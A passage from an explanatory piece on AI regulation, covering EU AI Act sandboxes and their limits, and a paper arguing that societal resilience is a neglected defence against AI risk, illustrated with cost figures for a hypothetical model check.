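The AI Act helps small companies mainly through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to have at least one running. It also created an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, that gives smaller companies priority. The CV-screening company would benefit most from learning early whether its bias test is good enough.

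Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for a sandbox. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward. When several laws apply, it also isn't always clear which authority is in charge. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities pointed out that the proposal for the new sandbox didn't expressly require their involvement. A company could leave the sandbox with the AI Office's approval of its methods and still face a data protection investigation.

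### Making society harder to damage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for ways to reduce risk besides aligning models and restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defence. It includes anything that helps society withstand misuse or accidents, such as fixing hospital software before someone attacks it.

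In the formula, resilience reduces L, the loss from a harmful model. If better computer security cut that loss from $50 billion to $25 billion, the check on Heron would break even at a chance of harm of about 2.1% instead of 1.03%. Better security would also protect people from models that national checks cannot cover, including stolen models and those published by foreign developers.

But building resilience takes time, and some dangers are much harder to prepare for than others. A bank can repair its software within weeks of learning about a flaw, while a country might need years to build the factories and laboratories needed to contain a new disease. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. A temporary check on models that help with biological weapons would fit that view if governments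 used the delay to prepare. They could then relax the check as their defences improved.

Kapoor and colleagues also ask how institutions could work faster. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would look for ways to make the trials more efficient, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. AI regulators could apply the same idea to their own reviews. In the Heron example, cutting the review from one month to one week would save about $150 million, fifteen times the cost of compliance, as long as the shorter review caught as many dangerous models.
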